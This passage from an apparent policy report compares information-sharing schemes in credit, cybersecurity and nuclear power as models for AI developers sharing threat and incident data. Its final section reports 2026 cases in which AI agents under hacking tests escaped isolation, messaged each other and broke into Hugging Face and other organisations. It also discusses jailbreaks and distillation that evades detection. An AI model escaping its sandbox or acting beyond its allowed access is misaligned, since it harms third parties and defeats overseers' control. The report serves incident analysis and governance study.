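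The ratings ran from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). Missed payments largely determined ratings of 3 to 5, but banks could use their own judgement to choose between 1 and 2. The choice was informative, since 3.6% of borrowers rated 1 defaulted within six months, compared with 21% of those rated 2. During the three months, banks downgraded 3.5% of the affected borrowers who had only one lender, presumably to make good customers look less attractive to rivals. They downgraded only about 0.25% of similar borrowers whose ratings were already public.

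Banks did the opposite for weak borrowers with several lenders, upgrading 2.9% of them, probably to stop the other lenders panicking and withdrawing their loans. The samples were small, and the evidence is statistically weaker for the downgrades than for the upgrades. But both changes fit the banks' interests, and banks made them even though the central bank audited a random sample of each bank's loans every month.

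AI developers would have similar discretion if they rated the severity of their own break-ins. If a group required members to grade their incidents from 1 to 5, a developer could report every incident and still hide how serious one was by calling a 4 a 2. Checkable facts, such as when the intruder got in, would be harder to distort. PayNet's data are more reliable than the Argentine ratings partly because it shares payment histories, which it can compare with other records.

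### Security companies with a minimum contribution

The Cyber Threat Alliance is a non-profit association of cybersecurity companies that exchange evidence of attacks, much of it automatically. The companies compete for the same customers, and each sees only some of the attacks. All members must connect to the alliance's platform and meet a minimum sharing requirement, according to the ISAO Standards Organization, which supports information-sharing groups.

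An algorithm scores what each member sends. The alliance told Computerworld that an observable, such as a network address used in an attack, earned 5 points if the alliance had not seen it before, and each piece of context about it earned 10. A company that sent 100 new addresses with no context would get 500 points, while one that sent only 15, each with three pieces of context, would get 525. The alliance expected to refine the formula as it learned which information its members valued.

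The formula gives a company nothing for repeating what others have already sent, so it has a reason to report quickly. It also rewards explaining an attack more than sending a long list of addresses. This is a more practical measure of a favour than one chip per alert, because alerts differ in value.

But a company that only wanted points could exploit the same formula by dividing one explanation into several pieces of context, or by sending addresses that attackers had used once and would never use again. The formula as described has no penalty for wrong information. It also gives points for observables that no other member has reported, which are the hardest for other members to confirm. It is unclear whether any member has tried this. Companies that sell security products have reputations to protect, and the other members would probably notice if one kept sending useless data.

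A fixed minimum also gives members little reason to exceed it. Each contributing member gets access to the platform and a copy of the shared database, which updates every five minutes by default. A company that contributes three times the minimum sees the same database as one that just meets it. BitTorrent had the same weakness. Proportional response would reward the larger contributor, but only by withholding some warnings from the smaller one.

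Daniel (2025), the alliance's president, writes in *How Threat Sharing Hones Your Competitive Edge* that the industry has struggled for decades to find ways to share good information on a large scale, "especially in the face of competitive pressures". He runs one of the best-known attempts, so his account is fairly strong evidence that a contribution rule doesn't solve the problem by itself.

The alliance is a useful model for sharing signs of misuse, because AI developers collect these while protecting their own services, just as security companies collect evidence while protecting customers. But it is a poor model for getting developers to report their own breaches, because a security company can meet the alliance's minimum contribution entirely with evidence of attacks on others, without disclosing an intruder in its own network.

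### A government programme with no minimum

The US government has run a similar exchange without a contribution rule since 2016. Automated Indicator Sharing, or AIS, is a free service for sending and receiving technical signs of cyberattacks. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency runs it under a 2015 law that also protects companies from liability for sharing. Companies have to accept the terms of use, but they can receive the data without sending any.

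The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general (DHS OIG) reviews the programme every two years. The figures below come from its 2025 report, *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing*. Participants include federal agencies as well as companies and other outside organisations.

| Year | Participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|
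| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 million |
| 2018 | 252 | 4.4 million |
| 2019 | 268 | 4.6 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

The programme grew for four years, then lost half its participants in a single year. The number of items shared held up in 2021 but collapsed in 2022, when a federal agency that had been sharing about 9 million items stopped. It recovered in 2024 because one cybersecurity company joined in March and added more than 4 million items to each of two collections, supplying 89% of one and 83% of the other. Without that company, the 2024 total would have been less than 2.3 million.

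Free-riding explains why the programme depends on so few contributors, but not why participants left. A free-rider should want to stay in a programme that gives it millions of warnings without having to contribute, unless the warnings aren't worth processing.

The poor quality of the shared information is a likely reason. DHS OIG (2020) found that participation and volume had grown but that the agency had made limited progress on quality. DHS OIG (2022) reached the same conclusion about the next two years. The information was "not always adequate to identify and mitigate cyber threats", according to a passage quoted by Inside Cybersecurity. A network address is of limited use to a defender who doesn't know when or why an attacker used it, which may be why the Cyber Threat Alliance gives twice as many points for context.

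DHS OIG put more emphasis on recruitment. Its 2024 report, as covered by The Record, blamed the decline partly on the lack of a strategy to attract and keep organisations that produce data. That may also be right, though new participants would be hard to keep if the data stayed poor. For the 2025 report, only 10 of the 135 participants DHS OIG approached gave feedback, and none were federal agencies. Those 10 called the service useful and effective, but organisations that had given up on it were presumably less likely to reply.

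The programme costs about $1 million a month to run. In 2025, the agency told DHS OIG that it had no near-term plan to close it, even if the 2015 law expired, and promised to finish weighing its costs and benefits by June 2026. The law has since lapsed twice, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). A temporary measure keeps its liability protections in force until 11 December 2026. Banks, utilities and other industries want those protections extended through 2035, according to DiMolfetta's *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (2026). In October, a longer renewal was stuck in the Senate because the responsible committee's chairman insisted on adding a provision about speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

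AI developers that wait for legal protection before they share may therefore find that it doesn't last. Even while the law was fully in force, participation in AIS halved, so protection from lawsuits was evidently not enough to keep participants. Such protection removes one reason not to share but doesn't give companies a reason to do so.

### Nuclear operators that inspect one another

In March 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Later that year, US nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their plants. No law or presidential order created INPO, and the operators pay for it themselves. The blogger Jack Devanney stresses both points in a post arguing that INPO works much better than the official regulator.

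Nuclear operators had good reason to care about each other's plants, because a serious accident anywhere can turn the public and regulators against every reactor. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japan shut down all its reactors for a time, including those the tsunami hadn't touched.

The Price-Anderson Act also requires the owners of all US reactors to contribute if an accident at one of them causes more harm than its own insurance covers. *Senate Hearing 107-666*, from the early 2000s, put the total cover at about $9 billion per accident, most of which would come from premiums that companies pay only after an accident. There were about a hundred reactors in operation, so each owner could have owed up to roughly $90 million per reactor for an accident at another company's plant. The hearing also raised the question of whether the companies would have the money.

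This gives operators a reason to pay for inspections. Suppose that inspecting a badly run plant lowers its chance of such an accident by one percentage point. The owner of each other reactor saves about $0.9 million on average, which is hardly enough to make it inspect the plant by itself, but together the other owners save almost $90 million. INPO prevents free-riding by charging every operator and organising the inspections centrally.

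In a peer review, INPO sends the plant a team that includes experienced staff from other operators. The team watches control room and maintenance work, reads records, talks to staff and compares what it finds with good practice elsewhere. INPO then reports to the plant's managers and gives the plant a grade. The reports are confidential, so managers can discuss their weaknesses without making them public. Devanney considers the inspectors' experience a major advantage, because people who have run a plant know where to look for trouble.

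Insurance gives nuclear plants much of their incentive to do well in INPO's reviews. According to Devanney, INPO membership is voluntary in theory, but a US plant would find it almost impossible to get insurance without it. *The NTPL Insurance Market Today* explains that most US property cover for nuclear plants comes from Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer owned by the companies it insures. Operators therefore pay for one another's damage as well as for harm to the public. The insurer considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums, so a poor review costs a plant money even if nothing has gone wrong.

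Operators also report events at their own plants to INPO, including faults that caused no harm. INPO looks for patterns and warns the other plants, and its teams later check whether each plant has acted on the warnings. This system is the closest precedent for an exchange in which AI developers both watch each other and report their own incidents. An operator that conceals a faulty valve has to expect that knowledgeable visitors will read the maintenance records and talk to the technicians. If they discover the fault, the operator risks a bad grade and higher insurance premiums.

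Nuclear plant operators risk less by sharing safety information than AI developers would. A company that runs a reactor in Ohio seldom loses customers to one that runs a reactor in Arizona, and it doesn't sell its safety methods. The official regulator already requires plants to report serious events and keeps its own inspectors on site, so reporting an event to INPO as well has little further consequence. An AI developer that let a rival's engineers read its security logs might reveal how it trains its models.

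Every INPO member owes a basic contribution and gets the same service, as under the minimum-contribution version of the access rule. An operator that lends more staff for inspections doesn't earn more warnings or a gentler review, so INPO isn't a favour exchange in the strict sense either. Its example supports making members accept both duties, but gives no evidence on whether a company that monitors more will report more.

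INPO's safety record is also hard to interpret. No US plant has had an accident on the scale of Three Mile Island since 1979, but the regulator also tightened its rules after that accident, and operators would have learned from it anyway. Devanney gives INPO most of the credit and has a low opinion of the regulator. He may underestimate how much the regulator's power to shut plants down makes operators more willing to cooperate with INPO's friendlier inspectors.

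After the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, operators around the world extended the model by founding the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which also offers its members peer reviews. WANO has no worldwide regulator or single insurer behind it. *The NTPL Insurance Market Today* suggests that peer review and similar regulation should make it easier for operators to insure one another, but finds little new mutual cover in the past ten years. Companies may accept inspection by their peers more readily than responsibility for their peers' losses.

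### What kept companies contributing

The table compares what each arrangement requires with what happens to a company that doesn't comply.

| Arrangement | What a company must contribute | How others check it | What it loses if it refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| PayNet | All its credit files | Audits, other members' data, public notices | Access to the data, and over time some of its best customers |
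| US consumer bureaus, for card payments | Nothing | No duty to check | Nothing |
| Cyber Threat Alliance | A minimum amount of threat data | A score for new observables and context | Access to the shared database |
| AIS | Nothing | No duty to check | Nothing |
| INPO | Fees, event reports and access to the plant | Visits by experienced operators | In practice, its insurance |

A contribution rule isn't always necessary. Lenders supply payment figures for almost every US mortgage and car loan without one, because they lose little by sharing and it encourages borrowers to repay. When card companies began to lose something by sharing, no rule stopped them from withholding data. Contribution rules matter most for information that a company has a reason to withhold, such as breaches of its own systems.

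Even then, the rule has to apply to something others can verify. The Cyber Threat Alliance can count what a member sends but can't easily tell what it has left out. PayNet and INPO can find omissions because they look at companies' own records. They are also the two that get companies to reveal their failures. Both keep those failures fairly quiet, since PayNet removes the lender's name and INPO keeps its reports confidential.

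Each of these features changes one of the three quantities in the access rule. Inspection raises the detection probability, insurance raises the value of membership, and confidentiality lowers the cost of disclosure. If confidentiality cut that cost from 5 to 2 in the original example, and an insurance requirement raised the value of membership from 8 to 20, the threshold detection probability would fall from 38% to 2/22, or about 9%. Even fairly poor monitoring might then be enough.

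AI developers could copy some of these practices without a new law. They could limit who sees a report and what it can be used for, and make access depend on contributions. It would be harder to make leaving the group expensive. Insurers might do it by refusing to cover developers outside the group, but a developer rich enough to cover its own losses could ignore them. Nuclear operators can't go without insurers in this way, because US law requires them to carry liability insurance.

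Inspection would be the hardest practice for AI developers to copy. They would probably prefer a neutral body to a team of competitors, and such a body could see far more than rivals watching from outside. But if independent inspectors could read every developer's logs, they would replace much of the monitoring that members exchange, and a developer's incentive to report would come from the inspectors rather than from the effort it put into monitoring others.

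### What the records leave out

Companies joined all of these arrangements voluntarily, so the records mostly cover companies that were willing to take part. Liberti and colleagues could study lenders' behaviour before they joined, because PayNet requires members to hand over old files. But they had no data on lenders that never joined, which may have had the most valuable customers to protect or the worst loans to hide. An AI exchange that began with a few enthusiastic developers could likewise look successful while the developers with the most serious incidents stayed out.

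The number of reports is also a poor measure of honesty. If a nuclear plant reports ten events one year and twenty the next, it may have become more dangerous or more open. Outsiders can't tell which without an independent measure of how many incidents occurred, and the same problem arises when an AI developer reports no break-ins.

PayNet comes close to having one, because loans leave traces elsewhere. Evidence about concealed safety problems usually comes only from the cases that came to light. In 2002, Tokyo Electric Power, a member of WANO, admitted falsifying safety inspection records at its reactors over many years. The authorities had learned of it from an inspector who had worked for a contractor, General Electric, not from another operator.

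## What AI developers have shared with one another so far

In March 2025, all six members of the Frontier Model Forum (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) signed a voluntary agreement to share information about threats to advanced AI models and dangers those models pose. Several of these companies compete for the same customers.

### What the members agreed to share

The Frontier Model Forum began by sharing information that companies were publishing anyway, which was easier than sharing confidential material. It helped notify researchers at the other companies when Anthropic published several jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards, and when OpenAI published its reports on misuse, according to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. Under the agreement, members can also share information they want to keep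 from the public, provided it fits one of three categories.

One category is weaknesses in AI models, such as jailbreaks and poisoned training data. Another is threats, meaning attempts to access models without authorisation or manipulate them. For these, members can share who they suspect, how the attackers work and what technical traces they leave. The last is "capabilities of concern", such as a model's ability to help someone develop a biological weapon, attack computer networks or act on its own.

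Members may use the information they receive for nine purposes, all related to safety and security, according to the Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 brief. These include detecting threats, testing models, improving safeguards and planning for incidents. If a member worked out from an alert which industries relied on a rival's model, it would break the agreement by telling its sales team. Canadian lenders, who kept sharing card payment data, face a similar limit on marketing.

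Members of the Frontier Model Forum had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures by February 2026, according to its *Progress Update*. The Forum had also used shared material to write guidance and build test datasets for dual-use prompts, requests that could serve either legitimate research or an attack. In May, the Forum said the sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies.

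This is reasonable evidence that members use the channel, but it doesn't show how much. The Forum hasn't published how many alerts members sent, which members sent them or whether any arrived in time to stop an attack. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), part of an outside assessment of AI companies, described the details of how the agreement is implemented and used as unclear. The Forum promised in May to publish more lessons over the coming months, but its *Publications* list, which runs to the end of July 2026, has no later report on sharing.

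The Forum hasn't published any minimum contribution either, or any penalty for a member that withholds information. If there are none, a member can receive everything and send nothing, as companies can in the US government's AIS programme. The other five members would probably notice if one never sent anything, but they couldn't tell whether it was withholding something or had found nothing, which is the same problem as in the chip models.

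Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, wants sharing channels to focus on useful information rather than volume. In his written testimony to Congress (Meserole 2026, *The AI Security Landscape*), he warns that important signals can get lost among too many technical details. The record of AIS supports him. But a group can care about quality and still count what its members share, as the Cyber Threat Alliance does with its points.

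The Forum also plans to try sharing with companies outside its membership, starting with other developers of advanced models. In theory, a larger group makes self-reports easier to sustain. In the opening example, a developer lost 4 by reporting and gained 3 from each rival's report. Going from six members to ten would lower the required discount factor from 0.27 to 0.15, if telling nine rivals hurt the developer no more than telling five. That is doubtful, because each new member could leak or exploit the report.

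### Whether known incidents fall within the agreement

The agreement's categories leave out some incidents that developers have found. The table applies the published definitions to cases from earlier sections and to two kinds of breach. The members' lawyers may read the definitions differently.

| Incident | Closest category | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| The A2Z influence operation | None | Poorly. The operators used models to write posts but didn't break into or manipulate them. |
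| The intrusions into Mexican government agencies | Capabilities of concern | Partly. The category covers what Claude could do in an attack, but less clearly the intruder's accounts. |
| The criminal who obtained API keys for several AI providers | Threats | Well. Using the keys is unauthorised access. |
| The theft of a member's own model | Threats | Well, but no published rule makes the member report it. |
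| A break-in by a member's model at another organisation | Capabilities of concern | Partly. A member could share what the model was able to do without describing the event. |

The Forum kept the scope narrow so that members would send each other information their technical teams could use. A narrow scope seems sensible for jailbreaks, which a rival can test against its own models the same day. But ordinary fraud and propaganda make up much of what developers find, and the A2Z case shows that a rival can hold evidence that a developer is missing.

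A member can also take part without revealing anything embarrassing. It could send dozens of jailbreaks that outside researchers found and stay silent about an intruder in its own network. Members of the Cyber Threat Alliance can do much the same.

### Distillation and the case for pooling evidence

The best-documented case of developers working together concerns distillation, the training of one AI model on the outputs of another. Developers distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones. Adversarial distillation copies another company's model against that company's terms, often through accounts that hide the user's identity. The copy can acquire the original's abilities without its safeguards.

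OpenAI and Anthropic accused Chinese companies including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of this in early 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Just Security, a law and policy website, dates the disclosures to February. Anthropic counted roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges with its models, according to the Office of Sen. Adam Schiff's *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). That is an average of about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily match.

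The Frontier Model Forum's brief *Adversarial Distillation* describes how someone trying to copy a model might ask it to set out its reasoning step by step, or to grade another model's answers and explain the marks. Teachers and researchers make the same requests, so a developer can learn little from a single account. It has to look for patterns across many accounts, but it sees only those on its own service.

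On 6 April, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies had begun sharing information through the Forum to detect adversarial distillation. It cited unnamed people familiar with the matter. On 23 April, the White House accused China of industrial-scale distillation. It also promised to tell US developers about foreign attempts and help them coordinate, according to the trade magazine Security Management.

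The cooperation may have been more limited than Bloomberg's April report suggests. In June, Meserole told Congress that competition law had led Forum members to take "a fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to identify distillation. He said they "have not had a conversation about how to counter it", as quoted in Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. Meserole was asking for clearer legal guidance, so he had some reason to stress the obstacles, but he also runs the channel and so should know what members discuss. Both accounts could be true if members exchanged some signs of distillation without planning a joint defence.

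In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI published a much fuller account in a joint advisory. The US agencies named six Chinese companies and said the companies deliberately spread their operations over several providers, platforms and routes "to avoid single-point detection". Some requests went through cloud companies or through middlemen who resold access. When a developer blocked one route, software switched automatically to another.

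Suppose a copier needs 12,000 answers a day, and each of four developers investigates any network that requests more than 5,000 a day. If the copier takes 3,000 from each, nobody investigates. If the developers pooled their counts, they would see all 12,000. If the copier's requests switch automatically between developers, a developer that blocks them without telling anyone may send the traffic to its rivals.

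The agencies also listed the models that each company copied. The table covers five of the companies.

| Company | Claude (Anthropic) | GPT (OpenAI) | Gemini (Google) | Grok (SpaceXAI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Moonshot AI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Alibaba | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| MiniMax | Yes | – | Yes | – |
| StepFun | Yes | Yes | – | – |

The sixth company, Z.AI, took data from both Claude and GPT. Every pair of US developers in the table therefore shares at least two adversaries, and Anthropic and OpenAI share five.

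This largely meets the password scheme's condition of symmetry, that signs of each party's trouble must appear where the other can see them. In that scheme, however, a thief takes the bookshop's own passwords to the travel site. A company that targets Claude for copying takes nothing of Anthropic's to OpenAI, so OpenAI sees a separate campaign by the same company. That helps Anthropic only if the two campaigns share something recognisable, such as a payment method, a network or a set of prompts. The agencies' account of shared routes and middlemen suggests that they often do.

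The Forum's membership matches the targets less well. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, is not a member, and neither are the middlemen who resell access. A copier can exploit both gaps.

Distillation also continued after the reported sharing began. By mid-2026, Z.AI had taken billions of tokens (fragments of text that models process) from GPT-5.5, which is newer than the models that led the field at the start of the year. In September, the agencies were still urging companies to set up intelligence sharing across organisations. Outsiders don't know how much members shared, so they can't tell whether the sharing was too limited to work or whether the campaigns would have been larger without it.

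Developers also have unusually strong reasons to cooperate against distillation, because a copied model competes with all of them, whichever one it came from. Meserole told Congress that distillation had helped to cut the US lead from 12–18 months to 4–6 months. A developer that helps a rival stop a copier therefore protects its own sales, as in the earlier example of a shared danger, where sending an alert was worthwhile even if the rival did nothing in return. We can't tell from this case whether developers would trade favours when only one of them was in trouble.

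Developers' announcements of distillation campaigns don't show that they would report embarrassing incidents. A developer that announces such a campaign admits that thousands of fake accounts got past its checks, but it appears as the victim of a foreign competitor, and the announcement helps it ask the government for protection. A developer that had left its own model poorly guarded would get much less sympathy.

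### Testing each other's models

AI developers came closest to exchanging monitoring favours in August 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for safety. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) notes in comments to the US competition authorities that the exercise covered only models already on sale.

As in the password scheme, each company spent its own staff's time looking for problems at the other. They took part together, so neither had to do a favour first and hope for one later. But safety tests are designed to find things a model might do. They wouldn't reveal that an intruder had copied the model or that a criminal was using it, so even frequent testing would miss most signs of misuse and breaches.

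Limiting the tests to released models also made the favour less valuable. Any customer can examine a released model, whereas a rival's tests of an unreleased one could find a fault in time to fix it before release. ICLE cites a March 2026 analysis suggesting that competition law may discourage joint tests of unreleased models. Commercial secrecy seems at least as good an explanation for the limit, because a company that tested a rival's next model would learn what the rival was about to sell.

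To turn such tests into a favour exchange, the companies would have to repeat them and make each company's effort depend on the other's effort in the previous round. They would need a way to judge that effort, since a company could run a few easy tests and report that it found nothing. Borrowing an idea from GUIDEX, the older network in which members sent each other disguised test questions, each company could train a few known faults into a special version of its model and see how many the other found. They would also have to agree beforehand who would see the results, because a developer that expected a rival to publish every fault would have reason to offer its safest model for testing.

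### Flaws that a rival may never hear about

Other evidence suggests that sharing is far from routine. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting flaws in AI products, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It found little evidence that developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors, even when several companies' models could plausibly have the same flaw. Some jailbreaks work on many models, so a report that reaches only one developer can leave the others exposed.

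Researchers who had found such flaws said they often had to fill in several forms with much the same information. One of OpenAI's forms had seven fields, while one from MITRE, a non-profit that catalogues attacks on AI systems, had 53. If a researcher gives up after the first form, it is up to the developer who received it to warn the others.

This is consistent with the Forum's account. Longpre and colleagues examined how developers handle reports from outsiders, and confidential sharing within the Forum would leave little public evidence. They consulted experts between June and August 2025, when the Forum's agreement was only a few months old. However, if members regularly passed on the reports they received, researchers would have less need to report the same flaw to every company. The simplest explanation is that members share selected findings but don't pass on most routine reports.

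Longpre and colleagues built a system, also called FLARE-AI, that would make some of this sharing unnecessary. A researcher fills in one form with six required fields and chooses which developers, security agencies and public databases should receive it. The system suggests recipients based on the models the researcher names.

FLARE-AI therefore lets the person who finds a flaw decide which companies hear about it. A developer can't keep a report from its rivals if the researcher has already sent it to them. In the terms of the access rule, this raises the detection probability without any work by competitors, much as a whistleblower does. It would help only with flaws that outsiders can find, and someone testing a developer's chatbot would rarely notice an intruder in the developer's network.

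### How far competition law explains the silence

Developers and their allies often blame competition law for the lack of sharing. US law forbids rivals from fixing prices or dividing up markets. Courts judge most other cooperation case by case, weighing its benefits against the harm to competition, so companies can't always be sure in advance what is legal.

The uncertainty has grown since December 2024, when the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors without replacing them. ICLE wants the agencies to restore a rule that treated most collaborations as safe if the participants together had no more than 20% of the market. The Forum's members probably have far more than that, so they would still need the separate guidance on security information that ICLE also recommends.

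Lawyers can delay sharing even when they eventually approve it. According to an article in Just Security, in-house lawyers can't simply authorise engineers to contact their counterparts at other companies, and formal opinions from the authorities often take months. By comparison, the attacker who tried similar techniques on roughly thirty AI companies needed about four days.

Cybersecurity companies had the same worry until 2014, when the two agencies said that competition law should not stop companies from sharing threat information. Congress passed a law protecting such sharing the following year. In July 2026, members of both parties introduced a similar bill for AI, the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act. It would protect developers that share information to deal with listed dangers, including distillation by China, help with weapons of mass destruction and some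 kinds of unauthorised access. A company would have to prove that it had acted in good faith and only to address those dangers. People who helped develop the proposal wrote the Just Security article, so it is not a neutral source on whether the bill is needed.

The politics have become harder because AI companies have also asked for an exemption that would let them slow down development together, which is much closer to limiting output than sending an alert is. FTC Chair Andrew Ferguson questioned their sincerity, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*, and the Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call it a ruse. The July bill would protect coordinated delays as well as information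 sharing, so opponents of a joint slowdown have reason to resist the whole bill.

Some lawyers think developers can already do more than they claim. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that several existing routes offer different degrees of protection and oversight. ProMarket, a publication on competition policy, recommends asking the Justice Department for a formal view before cooperating, partly so that a security coalition doesn't become a front for a cartel. This might suit a standing agreement such as the Forum's, because members could get the rules approved once and then send individual alerts without waiting for approval each time.

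Competition law could plausibly deter developers from planning a joint response to distillation, but it doesn't explain well why they stay silent about their own break-ins. A company can publish an account of its own breach without an agreement with its rivals. Anthropic and OpenAI already publish regular reports on misuse of their services. The July bill wouldn't stop customers from leaving or suing after a breach, so a developer would lose almost as much by reporting one as it does now.

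### Proposals for new bodies

Several groups proposed new channels in 2026. On 4 August, members of the Open Secure AI Alliance, an NVIDIA-led group of more than 120 organisations, announced plans for the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Under the draft principles, organisations would report AI security incidents and near misses in confidence and give timely notice to anyone affected, according to *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026). Members would analyse the incidents together and turn the lessons into guidance, tests and detection rules, and no single company could control the findings.

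SAFE would cover incidents more directly than the Forum's agreement does. It would include failed attempts by AI agents to cross a boundary. A security specialist quoted by Muncaster expects reports of these attempts to be the most valuable, because nobody publishes them now. Confidentiality might also work better than in the Forum, because it would be harder to guess which of 120 organisations had written a report.

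However, the draft principles include no minimum contribution and no penalty for concealment, and the organisers want to avoid blame and enforcement. Suppose confidentiality cuts the loss from reporting an incident from 5 to 2, while a developer whose concealed incident is discovered still loses 5. If the access rule also takes away access worth 8, the developer should report once the probability of detection reaches 2/13, or 15%. If the developer would keep its access, the threshold rises to 2/5, or 40%, which is slightly worse than the 38% in the original example without confidentiality. An exchange that doesn't penalise concealment might receive many reports of near misses but few of serious break-ins.

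In *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, Hersman (2026) proposes an AI threat fusion centre, where government and industry would share information about dangerous misuse. Intelligence agencies know which hostile groups want to use AI for weapons, but keep that knowledge classified. Developers know what their models can do and may see someone trying to use them this way. A developer that contributed its own evidence could therefore receive useful warnings in return, even if its rivals had nothing to offer.

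But the government can also punish a developer for what it learns. On 12 June 2026, it forced Anthropic to take down two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, over what Anthropic described as a narrow jailbreak. Anthropic restored access on 30 June. Hersman thinks the episode damaged trust and that a permanent centre would replace improvisation with routine. The takedown also showed developers what they could lose if the government heard about a weakness. They would probably want limits on how agencies could use their reports, like the limits Forum members have accepted on using one another's.

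Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning their own body, to be called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. They hope to launch it by early 2027 without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that it is modelled on FINRA, through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves. FINRA can fine and expel its members. With similar powers, the new authority could require developers to monitor one another and report their own incidents, and could punish those that did neither. The three companies would first have to agree to give it those powers over themselves.

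## The 2026 break-ins by AI models: who noticed and who was told

Between January and July 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into other organisations' computer systems during tests of their hacking skills. All four developers belonged to the Frontier Model Forum and had signed its sharing agreement. How they handled these incidents is the best available evidence of what AI developers do with bad news about themselves. But most of them didn't notice the break-ins for weeks or months, so during that time they had nothing to share.

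### How OpenAI learned what its agents had done

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym to test GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that it never meant to release. The models worked as agents, which plan and act with little human direction, in an environment that OpenAI had tried to isolate from the internet. They escaped and, between 11 and 13 July, compromised part of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets.

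Hugging Face noticed first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, announced that the company had detected an intrusion that week and reported it to law enforcement. The company knew that AI agents had carried out the attack, but not whose model they used.

According to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to strange activity in its network. A day later, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored online, and Hugging Face confirmed it had already replaced two of them after the attack. Hugging Face's investigation also found the address of an OpenAI server. OpenAI (2026) announced the connection on 21 July.

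Neither company could have solved the case so quickly alone, because OpenAI had the agents' files and Hugging Face had the list of stolen credentials. As in the password scheme, a match between the two was hard to explain except by a break-in.

OpenAI had seen warning signs for eight weeks. Around 26 May, one of its teams saw agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym test, but on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal server. They shut it down, and the next day OpenAI told JFrog, which makes the server's software, about the flaw. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again a day later.

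OpenAI acknowledges that some of these signs could have triggered an earlier response, and that the leaders in charge of detecting incidents hadn't understood what the messages meant. The company learned of the breach a week after it happened (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). A reward for telling rivals would have made little difference while the evidence wasn't reaching the right people inside OpenAI.

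Some of the evidence about the attack is independent, but almost all the evidence about OpenAI's response, including what its staff knew and when, comes from the company. Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and that about 700 had joined the attack. But the agreed scope excluded OpenAI's own investigation, and METR didn't see the company's report before publication.

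### One disclosure led to other searches

Anthropic began searching its own test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it reviewed 141,006 test runs and by the next day had found three incidents, the earliest from April. Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations, and the two that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed.

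All three incidents happened in exercises built by Irregular, the security-testing company whose staff helped write *AI Security Priorities*. Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access, but it did because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. Anthropic notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. It published its account on 30 July and encouraged other developers to make similar searches.

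OpenAI says Irregular told it on 29 July about a case involving OpenAI's models. An Irregular spokesperson said the company had notified all the relevant developers in late July, and that the same security issues were behind the incidents at Google and elsewhere (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*). Meta blamed its own case on a misconfiguration by Irregular (Gold, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*).

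The dates suggest that OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic's search, Anthropic then alerted Irregular, and Irregular alerted its other customers, including OpenAI. Irregular may have started looking by itself after 21 July, so Anthropic's message may not have been necessary. But Anthropic says explicitly that it searched because of OpenAI's disclosure. As in the A2Z case, a self-report had the same effect as a peer alert, although OpenAI did not know that Anthropic had anything to find.

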